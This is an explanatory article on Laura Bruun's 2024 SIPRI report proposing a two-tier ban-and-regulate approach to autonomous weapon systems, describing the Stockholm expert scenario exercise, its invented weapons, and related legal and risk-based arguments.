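# SIPRI's Two-Tier Proposal for Regulating Autonomous Weapon Systems

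## The report, its author and the exercise behind it

*Towards a Two-tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (August 2024), by Laura Bruun, is a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) on how states could ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. SIPRI, founded in 1966, is an independent institute that studies conflict, armaments and arms control. Bruun takes sole responsibility for the views in the report. She was then a researcher at SIPRI and is now a senior researcher in its programme on the governance of artificial intelligence. Before joining SIPRI, she worked at Airwars in London, where she assessed reports of civilian casualties from US and Russian airstrikes in Syria and Iraq. The foreign ministries of Sweden, the Netherlands and Switzerland paid for the project.

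Bruun suggests basing both tiers of regulation on human agency, meaning the ability of a weapon's users to reasonably anticipate and control its behaviour and effects. The first tier would ban designs and uses that undermine this ability in all circumstances. The second would place limits and requirements on all other autonomous weapons so that their users keep this ability. She offers these ideas as "pointers" for policymakers, not as a draft treaty. They came out of two days of discussion among invited experts about hypothetical weapons.

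### Autonomous weapons and the law of war

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and apply force to targets without human intervention. Its makers and users first give it a target profile, a general description of what it should hit, which might include the shape, heat signature and speed of a type of military vehicle. The weapon's sensors then scan the surroundings, and it strikes when the readings match the profile. A human operator may be watching and able to override the weapon, but it does not need the operator's input to strike.

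The person who launches such a weapon therefore sets the conditions for a strike some time before it happens. A commander who sends one to hunt tanks over a stretch of countryside knows the area and how long the weapon will fly, but not necessarily which tank it will hit, exactly when or where it will strike, or who will be nearby.

An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), includes mines in the category, along with the close-in guns that warships use against incoming missiles. It excludes drones that only steer themselves or lock on to a target a person has already picked, as well as software that advises commanders. Militaries today mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians,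 and almost always with an operator who can step in. The ICRC warns that these constraints are loosening. Diplomats at the UN usually speak of "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS). Bruun drops "lethal" because it describes a weapon's effects more than its design, and because a weapon that only wounds people or wrecks property raises the same questions.

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already applies to all of these weapons. ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* (2026) explain the three principles that matter most here:

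- **Distinction.** Those who attack must tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and may aim only at combatants and military objectives.
- **Proportionality.** They may not launch an attack if the civilian harm they should expect is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precautions.** They must do what is feasible to verify the target and keep civilian harm down, and must call the attack off if it becomes apparent that it would break either of the other two rules.

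Whether a person or object may lawfully be attacked can change quickly. A soldier who surrenders or is badly wounded becomes *hors de combat* (out of the fight), and nobody may attack that soldier any longer. Civilians lose their protection from attack only for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. A tank is a military objective by nature, while a pick-up truck becomes one by use when fighters mount a gun on it, and can lose that status when they remove the gun.

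A soldier with a rifle can check such things just before firing, but the user of an autonomous weapon has to judge them earlier and hope that they don't change. The ICRC concludes that commanders must satisfy themselves in advance that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active, allowing for changes they could reasonably foresee. Not all governments read the law so strictly, and the ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about what limits the existing rules contain. That disagreement is a large part of the case for new rules.

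### The Geneva talks and the problem of context

Governments discuss autonomous weapon systems mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. It has a general framework and, so far, five protocols on dangers such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and members can add more. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, cites the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a case in which members banned a weapon before anyone had used it.

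In 2016 the members set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons, which began work the following year. Despite its name, the group is a forum where national delegations negotiate while the ICRC, campaign groups and academics observe. In *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a 2025 briefing in New York, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, counted 128 parties to the convention and stressed that they include all the major military powers. He preferred a slow agreement that included those powers to a quick one that they would ignore.

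The drawback of having them there is that the members act by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) pointed this out when the November 2026 conference settled on two more years of discussion.

When Bruun took up the subject, a growing number of these states accepted a "two-tiered approach", which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. Earlier arms control agreements, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, have used the same structure. States agreed much less about what the two tiers should contain. They had not settled which technical features to ban, if any, or what limits would make the remaining weapons acceptable. They also disagreed about whether to decide these points by the law of war alone or to consider human rights law and ethics too.

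Proposals differed even on how to divide the tiers. Some put prohibitions and limits in the first tier and positive duties in the second, while others used one tier for a weapon's development and the other for its use. Bruun adopted the version with prohibitions in tier 1 and limits and requirements for everything else in tier 2, but said she did not mean to prejudge the final form.

She attributes part of the difficulty to a "context-dependency problem", an idea taken from earlier SIPRI research, including Boulanin, Goussac and Bruun's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2021), which studies the limits the law already places on these weapons. States find it hard to name limits in the abstract because so much depends on the weapon and where it operates. For example, a two-hour cap on flight time could give ample protection over an empty plain but be dangerously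 long over a town. Delegates also tend to picture different machines when they hear "autonomous weapon", so arguments about rules easily return to definitions.

Bruun addressed this by fixing the context first. People considering the same weapon and mission can argue about whether to allow its use, and they have to say why. She suggests that limits found this way can "arguably" be generalised to wider classes of weapons and situations. Her caution is justified, because moving from one invented case to a general rule is the least secure step in the method.

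SIPRI, the ICRC and the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) had each run a scenario exercise on autonomous weapons before this one. The method has since reached the talks themselves. UNODA lists four scenario workshops that UNIDIR offered to delegates during the GGE's session of August and September 2026.

### Two days in Stockholm

The exercise took place in Stockholm on 22 and 23 January 2024. SIPRI chose the participants for a spread of regions, genders, positions and expertise. They included military lawyers and policy advisers from governments on six continents, as well as people from civil society, universities and the ICRC.

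About two dozen people probably took part, though SIPRI's sources differ. Its notice of the event mentioned "25 military lawyers and government policy advisors", "as well as" select experts from the other groups. Read literally, this means that the 25 were all government participants and that others also attended. Yet Bruun thanks only 22 experts by name for sharing their views at the exercise, and not all of them are officials, since one is Netta Goussac, co-author of the 2021 SIPRI study. The participants met under the Chatham House Rule, which let them use what they heard but not reveal who said it.

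To decide what to ask them, Bruun reviewed the state of the Geneva debate. She found that nobody disputed a few basic points: autonomous weapons must comply with international law, and states must prohibit any that cannot operate within a responsible chain of command. There was also common ground that users may need to restrict the targets, duration and area of an attack. Most of this restates existing law. Beyond it she identified three threshold questions that states would have to answer before they could fill in the two tiers:

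1. Which objects and which people should never be the target of an attack with an autonomous weapon?
2. Can anyone ever use such weapons where civilians are present?
3. How predictable, controllable and traceable should the weapons be, in their design and in their use?

"Traceable" here means that an outcome can be followed back to the people responsible for it. There may be many such people, because Bruun counts as "users" everyone from the programmers and data labellers to the commander who orders the attack.

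The SIPRI team then wrote two scenarios around these questions, each with two variations. One scenario involved an invented anti-tank weapon and the other an invented anti-personnel weapon. Both weapons are loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target and then dive on it. Participants worked through each scenario in two phases that matched the two tiers.

The first phase resembled a weapons review, which a state carries out before adopting a new weapon. Such reviews normally cover legal questions, but Bruun wanted ethical and policy objections to count too. Participants received a description of the weapon's purpose, how it recognised targets, its test results, its known weaknesses and the role of the human operator. On an assessment template, they could mark the system as entirely permissible, permissible with limits or prohibited, or say that they needed more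 information. Anyone who wanted limits or a ban also ticked their grounds, which could be legal, ethical, operational, policy-related or other.

In the second phase the weapon went to war. State A is trying to win back a border area from State B, which began an offensive two months earlier, and participants learned the aim of the mission, the terrain and what State A knew about civilians there. Their task was now to name the control measures that would make this particular use acceptable. The second template grouped the possibilities under three headings:

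| Kind of control | Examples on the template |
|---|---|
| Over the system | Limits on target types, area, duration and the weapon's effects; fail-safe requirements |
| Over the environment | No civilians or civilian objects present; situational awareness; exclusion zones, barriers or warnings |
| Through human–machine interaction | Supervision; the ability to intervene and deactivate; specific training for users |

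Participants answered yes or no to each item and could add others. They also explained why the measure was necessary and who should carry it out, when and how.

The template gave the experts a list of controls to choose from, which may partly explain why they later converged on some of them, such as training for users. The variations also changed several things at once, so a tick on a form could not show which change had influenced a participant, though the discussion could. For example, the first variation on the anti-tank weapon added machine learning, made target recognition more accurate and moved the mission from empty land to an area between two villages.

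Both weapons were mobile systems intended mainly for environments where operators cannot communicate with the weapon after launch. Judging by the ICRC's description of current practice, most autonomous weapons now in service are very different. The exercise focused on contested cases, which is sensible if the aim is to find out where people disagree, but it reveals little about the defensive systems that navies and armies have used for years.

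Bruun names three drawbacks of the scenario exercise. Preparing for it takes time and staff, so participants from well-resourced governments may have more influence on the discussion (she notes that the diplomatic talks have the same bias). The exercise also risks normalising the weapons, because asking which restrictions would make a system acceptable can look like conceding that some would, and certain states and campaigners hold that some of these systems should not exist at all. The third drawback is that most participants were IHL lawyers. Participants often raised ethical objections but rarely spelled them out, and Bruun thinks the make-up of the group and the legal slant of the scenarios may explain this. The limited discussion of ethics is therefore poor evidence that the ethical case is weak.

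Another limitation is that Bruun does not publish counts of how many participants held each view, although the first template had boxes that SIPRI could have tallied. She writes instead that "most" held a view, or "about half", or "a handful", or that "everyone seemed to agree". In a group of two dozen, two or three changes of mind could turn "about half" into a minority. The experts were also a selected group, not a sample of governments, so even exact proportions would be weak evidence of wider opinion.

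A discussion like this can be a good way to bring out the range of positions and the reasons behind them. It can also identify the occasional case that nobody in a deliberately mixed group will defend, and that finding deserves more weight than any of the majorities. The majorities are also hard to apply to the talks in Geneva, where decisions require consensus. A single government could block a proposal that nearly all of the experts liked, and because of the Chatham House Rule, readers cannot tell whether a dissenter spoke for such a government.

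## Two invented weapons and how the experts judged them

Bruun describes both weapons in an annex that gives their speeds, sensors, test results and missions. The annex is more precise than her main text and contradicts it in places, so it is the better guide to what the participants were judging.

### The anti-tank weapon

Alpha-100 is a loitering munition for destroying tanks and other armoured vehicles in places where an operator cannot reach it by radio. It can circle over 20 square kilometres for up to two hours, and its armour-piercing warhead has a blast of only about three metres. Infrared cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) record an object's shape, heat and height. Software compares these readings with a library of enemy vehicles, following rules that programmers wrote. In tests the weapon recognised targets with 85 per cent accuracy over open ground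 in clear daylight, and 65 per cent in cluttered surroundings. It has not been trained to recognise things it must not hit, and it cannot recognise people.

State A wants to send the weapon over an unpopulated combat zone where nobody has seen civilians since the war began. Most participants tolerated this. A tank will almost certainly still be a lawful target in two hours, so the user can make the legal judgement well before the strike. Some participants would allow attacks only on large, stationary military objects of significant military value, which would rule out moving tanks. A few objected to striking any vehicle with a crew inside, because they thought it "dehumanizing" for an autonomous weapon to harm people even indirectly.

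The first variation, renamed Alpha-500, replaces the hand-written rules with machine learning. Developers train the software on labelled examples until it can recognise targets, and its accuracy rises to 95 per cent in controlled, uncluttered tests. It can tell a tank from a bus, and it deactivates itself if it detects a civilian object within 20 metres of the target. But the mission is also harder, because the tanks are now in a rural area between two villages and State A cannot rule out that civilians are present.

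In the second variation, the weapon also targets pick-up trucks with gun turrets. It strikes only if it detects both the truck and the turret, and its accuracy is 88 per cent. Bruun's main text mistakenly gives this figure for the first variation. The target area is a highway between two of State B's military sites. Civilians normally use the road, though State A's surveillance drones have detected none on it since the fighting started.

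Every participant wanted much stricter controls on this version. More than half would never let an autonomous weapon attack objects that count as military only because of how they are used, since a truck, for example, could lose that status after launch. Some also doubted that any system could reliably tell a turret from a civilian load of similar shape. The ICRC likewise worries that soldiers' utility trucks can look just like the trucks civilians use to flee.

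The other participants thought the answer depended on where the truck was, how much its destruction would matter and what State A would use instead. They favoured strict limits on the attack's area, duration and scale over a complete ban, and some would also prohibit such attacks wherever civilians might be present. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), a legal article defending autonomous weapons, makes a similar case about anti-tank weapons that might mistake construction vehicles for armour. It argues that this risk makes some uses unlawful but not the weapon itself, which may still be the most discriminate way available to destroy an important target.

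### What an accuracy rate leaves out

Many participants thought 85 per cent accuracy was too low for any autonomous weapon in any setting. Others wanted to know what would happen in the remaining 15 per cent of cases, and could accept the weapon if it would just hit the ground and do no excessive harm. Both groups agreed that accuracy of 50 per cent or less would probably make a weapon inherently indiscriminate, and so unlawful to use anywhere.

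These thresholds are hard to interpret because the annex never defines "accuracy" beyond saying that it concerns target recognition. It could mean the share of tanks that the weapon recognises, the share of all objects that it classifies correctly, or the share of its chosen targets that really are tanks. A simple calculation, which is this reference's own and not SIPRI's, shows how much this matters. Suppose that an area contains 10 tanks and some other objects, and that the weapon classifies both groups with the same accuracy:

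| Objects in the area | Accuracy | Tanks correctly identified | Other objects mistaken for tanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tanks, 90 others | 95% | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 tanks, 90 others | 85% | 8.5 | 13.5 |
| 10 tanks, 10 others | 85% | 8.5 | 1.5 |

With 90 other objects around, about a third of the 95 per cent weapon's identifications are wrong, compared with about three-fifths of the 85 per cent weapon's. With only 10 other objects around, the 85 per cent weapon makes a third as many mistakes as the 95 per cent weapon makes around 90. Alpha-100 could therefore be safer over empty land than Alpha-500 is between two villages, despite its lower score.

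The calculation does not account for what the other objects are. Mistaking a rock for a tank wastes a munition, while mistaking a bus for one may kill everyone on board. Real systems also usually make one kind of error, false alarms or missed targets, more often than the other. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, studies software that proposes targets to human operators and describes a trade-off that would also apply to autonomous weapons. A stricter standard for what counts as a target produces fewer false alarms but misses more real targets. Wolf treats measuring the false-alarm rate as the first step in deciding whether a method of selecting targets is lawful, but the accuracy figures in the annex do not provide that rate.

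### Machine learning and explanations

About half of the participants ruled out machine learning for target recognition, even though it made the anti-tank weapon more accurate. Engineers can observe such a system's inputs and outputs but may not understand how it gets from one to the other. These participants thought that users could not properly anticipate or control a weapon they did not understand. The other half replied that users could make up for some unpredictability by limiting the area and duration of the attack.

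The ICRC compares using a weapon whose output nobody can understand, predict or explain to firing blind. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that a weapon only has to be predictable enough for a particular mission, and that less predictable weapons should have fewer permitted uses. This disagreement affects every version of the two weapons except the original Alpha-100, because the other five rely on trained software. Anyone who rejected machine learning outright had reason to reject those five before considering their targets.

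The participants agreed far more about online learning, in which a weapon keeps learning after activation and may change its targeting criteria without its users' knowledge. Bruun writes that "most" participants considered this impermissible for target recognition and then that "everyone seemed to agree", so few, if any, disagreed. Neither invented weapon has this feature. Most known military systems that use machine learning don't have it either, because their developers freeze the software at the end of training.

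Participants also disagreed about how machine learning affects responsibility. About half thought that a weapon must be "explainable", meaning that people can understand how its algorithm reaches a result. Otherwise, they argued, investigators could not trace a violation to its source. The other half said that the law of war does not require this, and that clear roles and limits on use are enough to establish who was responsible.

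The two sides may have had different questions in mind. An investigator can often find out who approved a weapon, who tested it and who launched it without knowing why the software classified a bus as a tank. But to decide whether any of those people was at fault, the investigator may need to know whether they could have foreseen the error, which is harder to establish when the system is opaque. Everyone did seem to agree that it is highly problematic to use an autonomous weapon without arrangements for tracing earlier decisions, including those made in programming and testing.

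### The anti-personnel weapon

Beta-100 is smaller and stays in the air for up to 20 minutes. The annex lists its range as 15 square kilometres, though one of Bruun's figures shows 20. It is meant to clear trenches where remote-controlled systems are not an option. It uses deep learning, a form of machine learning based on many-layered neural networks, to find people who are visibly armed and in uniform. Its training data included saws, shovels and video cameras so that it would be less likely to mistake them for guns.

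The weapon does not attack if it detects arms raised above the head, and it recognises medical, UN and press emblems with 88 per cent accuracy. It recognises targets with 85 per cent accuracy in clear daylight and 65 per cent at night. State A plans to use it against trenches in unpopulated mountains, where there may be medics or journalists.

A uniform and a gun are only indirect evidence that someone is a lawful target. Wolf notes that soldiers are lawful targets because they belong to the enemy's armed forces, and that a uniform is normally a reliable sign of this in a conventional war between states. But a uniform does not show whether the soldier can still fight. An unconscious soldier with a rifle strapped to his chest might meet both of Beta-100's criteria, and the annex does not mention any ability to recognise wounds.

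Participants split evenly on this weapon. Opponents thought the risk of hitting wounded or surrendering soldiers was too high even with no civilians around. They also doubted that anyone could translate the signs of surrender or injury into data, because those signs depend heavily on context.

The ICRC makes the same argument in more detail. There is no single agreed gesture of surrender, and states disagree even about whether a white flag means surrender or a wish to negotiate. A soldier putting down a weapon may look to a sensor much like one about to raise it. Wounded soldiers may lie still, gesture incoherently or move towards enemy lines for help. The ICRC thinks an army that used large numbers of weapons unable to recognise such people might violate the ban on denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

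Those who would permit Beta-100 replied that its users, not the weapon, judge whether soldiers are still in the fight, and do so when they activate it. These experts said existing practice allows some delay between that judgement and the strike if the area and duration of the attack are very strictly limited.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* supports this side with Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects victims of war. The article covers people who "should be recognized" as out of the fight, which depends on the information reasonably available to the attacker. An artillery crew some distance away is not legally expected to know that an enemy is helpless, even if an infantryman in a trench might be able to see and hear it. Wounded soldiers who keep fighting remain lawful targets, and those who want to surrender must make that clear.

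The comparison with artillery does not fit Beta-100 well, because the weapon does a job infantry would otherwise do and uses cameras to pick out individual people. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* itself says that an autonomous weapon's sensors and its distance from the fighting affect how well it can recognise a helpless soldier. By that reasoning, Beta-100's users might have to meet a standard closer to the infantryman's than to the artillery crew's. Several participants said they would not use such a weapon even if the law allowed it, for reasons of ethics, human rights or wider policy.

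In the first variation, Beta-100 uses facial recognition and a library of photographs and videos to find high-ranking enemy commanders. State A would use it in cities instead of precision airstrikes. Bruun reports no separate verdict on this case.

The second variation targets civilians who are directly participating in hostilities. The weapon infers an "intent to use force" from people's carried weapons, posture and apparent emotions. The annex lists tone of voice among the emotional cues, although the weapon has only cameras and lidar and cannot detect sound. The annex also gives no mission for this variation, so the participants had to judge it mainly on its design.

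All the experts found this weapon unacceptable. They said that even people struggle to judge in real time whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The civilian keeps legal protection if the motive is personal gain but loses it if the aim is to help the enemy, and a weapon can't detect that motive with a camera.

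A few participants could imagine exceptions if the weapon responded to actions, such as firing a gun, and if both the technology and the surroundings were reliable enough. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* similarly suggests that a machine could recognise people who are pointing weapons at friendly forces or at others protected by the law, and that a cautious system would treat lookouts and suppliers as civilians unless there was conclusive evidence against them. Almost all participants still held that nobody should ever design or use an autonomous weapon to attack civilians, whatever criteria it used.

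### Civilians nearby and operators out of reach

All participants wanted more controls when civilians might be present in a scenario. Some would never use autonomous weapons in such places, because users cannot judge in advance how much harm an attack will do when people are moving around. Many would accept a weapon there only with real-time supervision and human intervention. Bruun comments that this would take it outside her definition of an autonomous weapon. That is true if an operator must approve each strike, but her definition includes weapons that a supervisor can override.

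Others thought tighter limits on area and duration could address the risk. They added that under the rule of proportionality, an important target can justify a greater risk to civilians. The United States has argued in Geneva that a ban could be counterproductive because, when forces are defending a populated area, an accurate autonomous weapon with a small payload might endanger fewer civilians than the alternatives.

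*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* takes this argument further with an imaginary enemy headquarters in a city. Five to ten civilians work inside, and the target is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. An autonomous drone would kill the soldiers, but also three to five of the civilians because it sometimes mistakes brooms for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. The article concludes that the attacker may use the drone and would break the law by choosing the bomb.

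An obvious objection is that the bomb kills civilians incidentally, while the drone picks them out and shoots them. The article's reply is that the commander is attacking the headquarters in either case, and the drone is only carrying out a process. The ICRC counts each selection and engagement of a person or object as a separate attack, which must itself comply with the law. On that view, the commander cannot excuse a predictable strike on a cleaner on the grounds that the headquarters around her is a lawful target. The drone's legality therefore depends partly on what counts as an "attack", and the ICRC acknowledges that views on this differ.

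Bruun noticed a similar difference among her participants. Some judged weapons by whether autonomy would reduce harm compared with the alternatives. Others thought the law requires human evaluation and judgement throughout an attack, however good the technology becomes. More test data might change the minds of the first group but would not answer the second group's objection.

The same disagreement affected the discussion of supervision. Many participants believed control means being able to cancel an attack until the last minute. Some of them would allow unsupervised weapons only in very narrow cases, such as an attack on a large, fixed military installation with no civilians nearby. Others considered constant supervision desirable but not legally required, and would expect it only where the wider operation makes it feasible. They thought users could exercise judgement without watching the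 weapon all the time. They had a practical reason to resist a stricter rule, because a weapon that works without a radio link can operate despite jamming and in places too dangerous for troops.

The ICRC says that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse the user from precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. If a remotely piloted drone could carry out the strike and let its operator call it off, the law might require the attacker to use the drone. This argument is weaker in the main setting for Alpha-100 and Beta-100, where remote control is unavailable, though the attacker could still have other options.

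Most participants tolerated the original Alpha-100, even though it hunts tanks for two hours and nobody can stop it during that time. This is also hard to reconcile with the strict view of control. Without a vote count, it is impossible to tell how many participants held both opinions.

### How the uncertainties add up

Bruun finds a pattern behind many of these judgements. A scenario can be unpredictable because of the system (for example, if it uses machine learning), the target (if it is not military by nature) or the environment (if civilians may be present). Participants often accepted one source of unpredictability if the rest of the situation was stable enough to compensate. Once there was more than one, most found the combination "problematic, if not impermissible". She does not score the scenarios herself, but applying her three variables to the annex gives these counts:

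| Scenario | System | Target | Environment | Count | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-100: tanks on empty land | No | No | No | 0 | Most tolerated it |
| Variation 1: tanks between villages | Yes | No | Yes | 2 | Divided over machine learning and civilians |
| Variation 2: armed pick-up trucks | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 | More than half would never allow such targets |
| Beta-100: soldiers in trenches | Yes | Yes | Arguable | 2 or 3 | Even split |
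| Variation 1: commanders in cities | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 | No separate verdict |
| Variation 2: civilians judged to be fighting | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 | All found it unacceptable |

The lowest score went with the most favourable verdict, but otherwise the scores and verdicts match only loosely. Beta-100 scores at least two, yet half of the participants would permit it under strict controls. Its target score is debatable, since soldiers are lawful targets from the start but can surrender or be wounded at any moment. Its environment is also hard to score, because State A expects no civilians in the mountains but cannot rule out medics and journalists. The armed trucks and the civilians judged to be fighting both score three, although participants disagreed only about the trucks.

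None of the six scenarios has exactly one source of unpredictability, so the exercise did not directly test the step from one source to two. The closest evidence comes from the discussion of individual features, in which about half of the participants rejected machine learning even without any other complication, and nearly all of them rejected online learning in every context. For these participants, a single feature was enough to reject a weapon, even on empty land.

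## What the two tiers would contain

### Four ways to divide the tiers

Bruun lists four of the structures under discussion:

| Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|
| Prohibitions and limits | Positive requirements |
| Limits and requirements for development | Limits and requirements for use |
| Prohibitions | Limits and requirements |
| A ban on "fully" autonomous weapons | Limits and requirements for "partially" autonomous weapons |

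Her own version puts only prohibitions in tier 1 and limits them to types and uses of autonomous weapons that are unlawful in all circumstances.

The choice affects what states have to agree on. If tier 1 also contains limits, it would include a cap on flight time as well as the outright bans. If the tiers separate "fully" from "partially" autonomous weapons, states must define "fully" before they can ban anything. A narrow definition might cover no weapon that any army wants to build, while a broad one might cover the original Alpha-100, which nobody can recall once it loses radio contact but which most of the experts tolerated over empty land.

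### Human agency as the common basis

The experts in Stockholm disagreed about machine learning, armed trucks and soldiers in trenches. But Bruun found that most, and perhaps all, of their judgements rested on the same idea, that people should make targeting decisions and users must therefore keep the ability to make them. She calls this ability human agency, though she acknowledges that the term has other meanings.

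Participants cared about it for different reasons, most commonly legal ones. A commander cannot weigh civilian harm against the military advantage "anticipated" from an attack without some idea of what the weapon will do. Investigators also need to trace a violation to the people responsible, and several participants added that governments answer to their citizens for how and where they use force. The operational reasons were that commanders do not want to lose control of their own weapons or escalate a conflict by accident. The ethical reason was concern for the people the weapon might harm.

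This makes agency attractive as a basis for negotiation, because a government can accept the principle without accepting anyone else's reasons for it. But different reasons can lead to different requirements. A commander who wants a reliable weapon might be satisfied by good test results, while someone who thinks a machine should never select a person to kill would object regardless of the results.

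In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the ICRC proposed a similar role for human control, saying that this principle should guide the drafting and interpretation of a treaty even if the text does not list it as a requirement. Bruun would build human agency into the structure of both tiers.

### Tier 1: what no safeguard can fix

Bruun suggests a ban on designing or using autonomous weapons whose behaviour and effects people cannot reasonably anticipate, control and trace back. Many states have already proposed similar bans, but the experts struggled as much as governments to name features or uses to ban. Many of the experts thought that few technical features, if any, are unlawful in themselves, at least under the law of war.

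Online learning for target recognition came closest to being agreed on. Before a weapon enters service, developers test it and reviewers assess the results, which commanders later rely on to plan attacks. If the software changes its targeting criteria after launch, those results apply to an earlier version of the weapon. Limits on area and duration also help less than they do with other kinds of machine learning, because they restrict where and for how long the weapon can strike but not what it may come to treat as a target.

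The ICRC reaches a similar conclusion from existing law, which prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. Users must be able to direct a weapon at a specific military objective and limit its effects in all normal or expected circumstances of its use. The ICRC thinks a machine-learning weapon whose functioning can change during an attack would probably fail this test. It has the same concern about complex swarms, in which many machines together may behave in ways that none would alone.

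The ICRC's proposed ban would go further than Bruun's by covering weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. About half of the Stockholm experts thought the law does not require explainability, so they would have reason to resist that part of the ban.

### Tier 2: duties and combinations

Bruun found more agreement on what people should know and do. Users would need to understand what triggers the weapon, how often it fails in different surroundings and how well it distinguishes real targets from false ones. Developers and buyers would therefore have to test it in simulations that match its operating environment as closely as possible. Those who deploy it would need training in how it behaves there and how it interacts with other systems. They should also know how developers programmed it and what data they used to train it, because investigators may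 need this later.

Users would also need extensive knowledge of the environment, since readings from the environment trigger the strike. Bruun interprets this broadly, to include reliable information about civilian movements well beyond the target area and up-to-date information about movements within it. This could be hard to get. In the anti-personnel scenario, State A cannot fully observe the trenches where it wants to use Beta-100, though it considers movement there "relatively predictable". Armies also want these weapons for places where jamming cuts radio links, and up-to-date information may be hard to get there too. The experts agreed that such knowledge matters, but they did not settle how much is enough.

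The remaining requirement is clear responsibility, which would extend from programmers and data labellers to the officials who buy the weapon and the commanders who plan its use. States would need institutions that assign these roles and make them known. A rule might specify, for example, what developers have to know about the intended environment. Bruun does not say whether any of these requirements should be legally binding. They could spell out the existing duty to take precautions in attack, or serve only as good practice.

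Tier 2 would also contain limits, and Bruun sees most scope for limits on combinations of target, place and technique. For instance, a state might accept machine learning against tanks in a desert but not against pick-up trucks on a road that civilians use. Two CCW protocols already restrict such combinations. Amended Protocol II restricts the use of anti-personnel mines in areas where civilians are present, and Protocol III prohibits attacks with air-delivered incendiary weapons on military objectives within a concentration of civilians.

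A limit that depends on a weapon's software would need records or inspections to enforce it, because witnesses cannot tell from the outside whether a drone recognised its target with hand-written rules or machine learning. By contrast, they can often tell whether an incendiary bomb came from an aircraft and whether it fell on a town.

### Lessons from earlier treaties

In a later article, Bruun draws three lessons from older two-tiered agreements, including the treaties on chemical weapons, cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines.

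The first is that states can ban something without defining a class of weapons. India has argued that states must define autonomous weapons before they can regulate them. Pakistan and Palestine disagree, partly because autonomy is a capability that armies can add to existing weapons. Past bans have applied to physical types of weapon, functions (such as detonating when a person comes near), effects (such as permanent blindness) and uses. Bruun thinks functions are the most relevant category here. States could ban autonomous functions that leave people without the necessary control over targeting.

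Her second lesson is that restrictions can clarify what general legal duties mean for a particular weapon. For example, the law requires "feasible precautions", and for mines Amended Protocol II specifies duties to mark, fence and clear mined areas. The protocol on blinding lasers mentions training for armed forces.

The third is that a treaty can address more than compliance with the law of war. States restricted anti-personnel mines partly because they considered them inhumane. Bruun adds that perceived military usefulness has probably shaped past agreements more than anything else. Outright bans in the CCW mainly cover weapons that armies did not want. When states could not agree in the CCW on mines and cluster munitions, supporters of stronger rules negotiated separate treaties outside it.

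She also notes that autonomous weapons, unlike most earlier subjects of arms control, have no characteristic effect, such as poisoning or blinding, that makes them unlawful. An agreement based on human agency would therefore regulate how people make decisions more than it would regulate a technology, perhaps for the first time in arms control.

### The recommendations and the easier tier

The 2024 report ends with three recommendations. Bruun advises states to use scenarios, internally and in international meetings, but combine them with other methods, including work that starts from general principles. She asks them to explain their ethical objections and decide what role ethics should play. She also recommends working out which features and uses undermine human agency, alone or in combination. She would start with machine learning for target recognition, places where civilians are present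 and targets whose legal status depends on context. She thinks rules based on agency would remain relevant as the technology changes.

Bruun expects states to agree more easily on tier 2 than on tier 1. The experts' discussion supports this, but agreement may be easier partly because the tier 2 requirements are still general. A government can endorse training and "sufficient" knowledge without giving up any weapon, and disagreement may return when negotiators specify how much of each they require.

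### What counts as "reasonable"?

The agency test has the same difficulty because it uses the word "reasonably". All the experts could agree that users must reasonably anticipate and control a weapon, but the test did not resolve their dispute over whether machine learning made this impossible. Half thought it did and half did not.

One reply is that the law of war already relies on such words. Commanders must judge what harm is "excessive" and which precautions are "feasible", and more detailed rules can reduce disagreement. Tier 2 could do this for "reasonably" by specifying what users must know and where they may use a weapon. Tier 1 would then cover weapons that users still cannot control when they follow all of those rules. This makes the relationship between the tiers clear, but states cannot finish tier 1 until they have made progress on the harder details of tier 2.

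Another approach is to measure the risk. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues point out that predictability is a spectrum, so a ban on unpredictable weapons needs a cut-off point. They also argue that predictability should not be the only criterion, since a highly unpredictable weapon might be acceptable if it could do almost no harm.

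The method adapts a framework the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses for climate risks. Assessors look at the hazard, including the weapon's payload and degree of autonomy; who and what is exposed to it; how vulnerable they are; and which responses, such as remote deactivation, could reduce the harm. They then estimate the severity and likelihood of harm and use a grid to find the risk level. In the illustrative grid, "serious" harm counts as a negligible risk if its probability is below 20 per cent, a high risk from 20 to 60 per cent and an extreme risk above that.

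The assessors also consider the quality of their evidence. A low probability based on weak evidence may deserve the same treatment as a higher one based on strong evidence. For serious harm, moving up one column of the grid changes the rating from negligible straight to high, so the rating can depend heavily on how much the assessors trust the test data.

The next step is to decide how much risk the international community should accept. Blanchard and colleagues suggest a formula from the legal theorist Robert Alexy, which in words is:

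*Weight = (interference with a principle × value of that principle) ÷ (importance of the military interest × value of that interest)*
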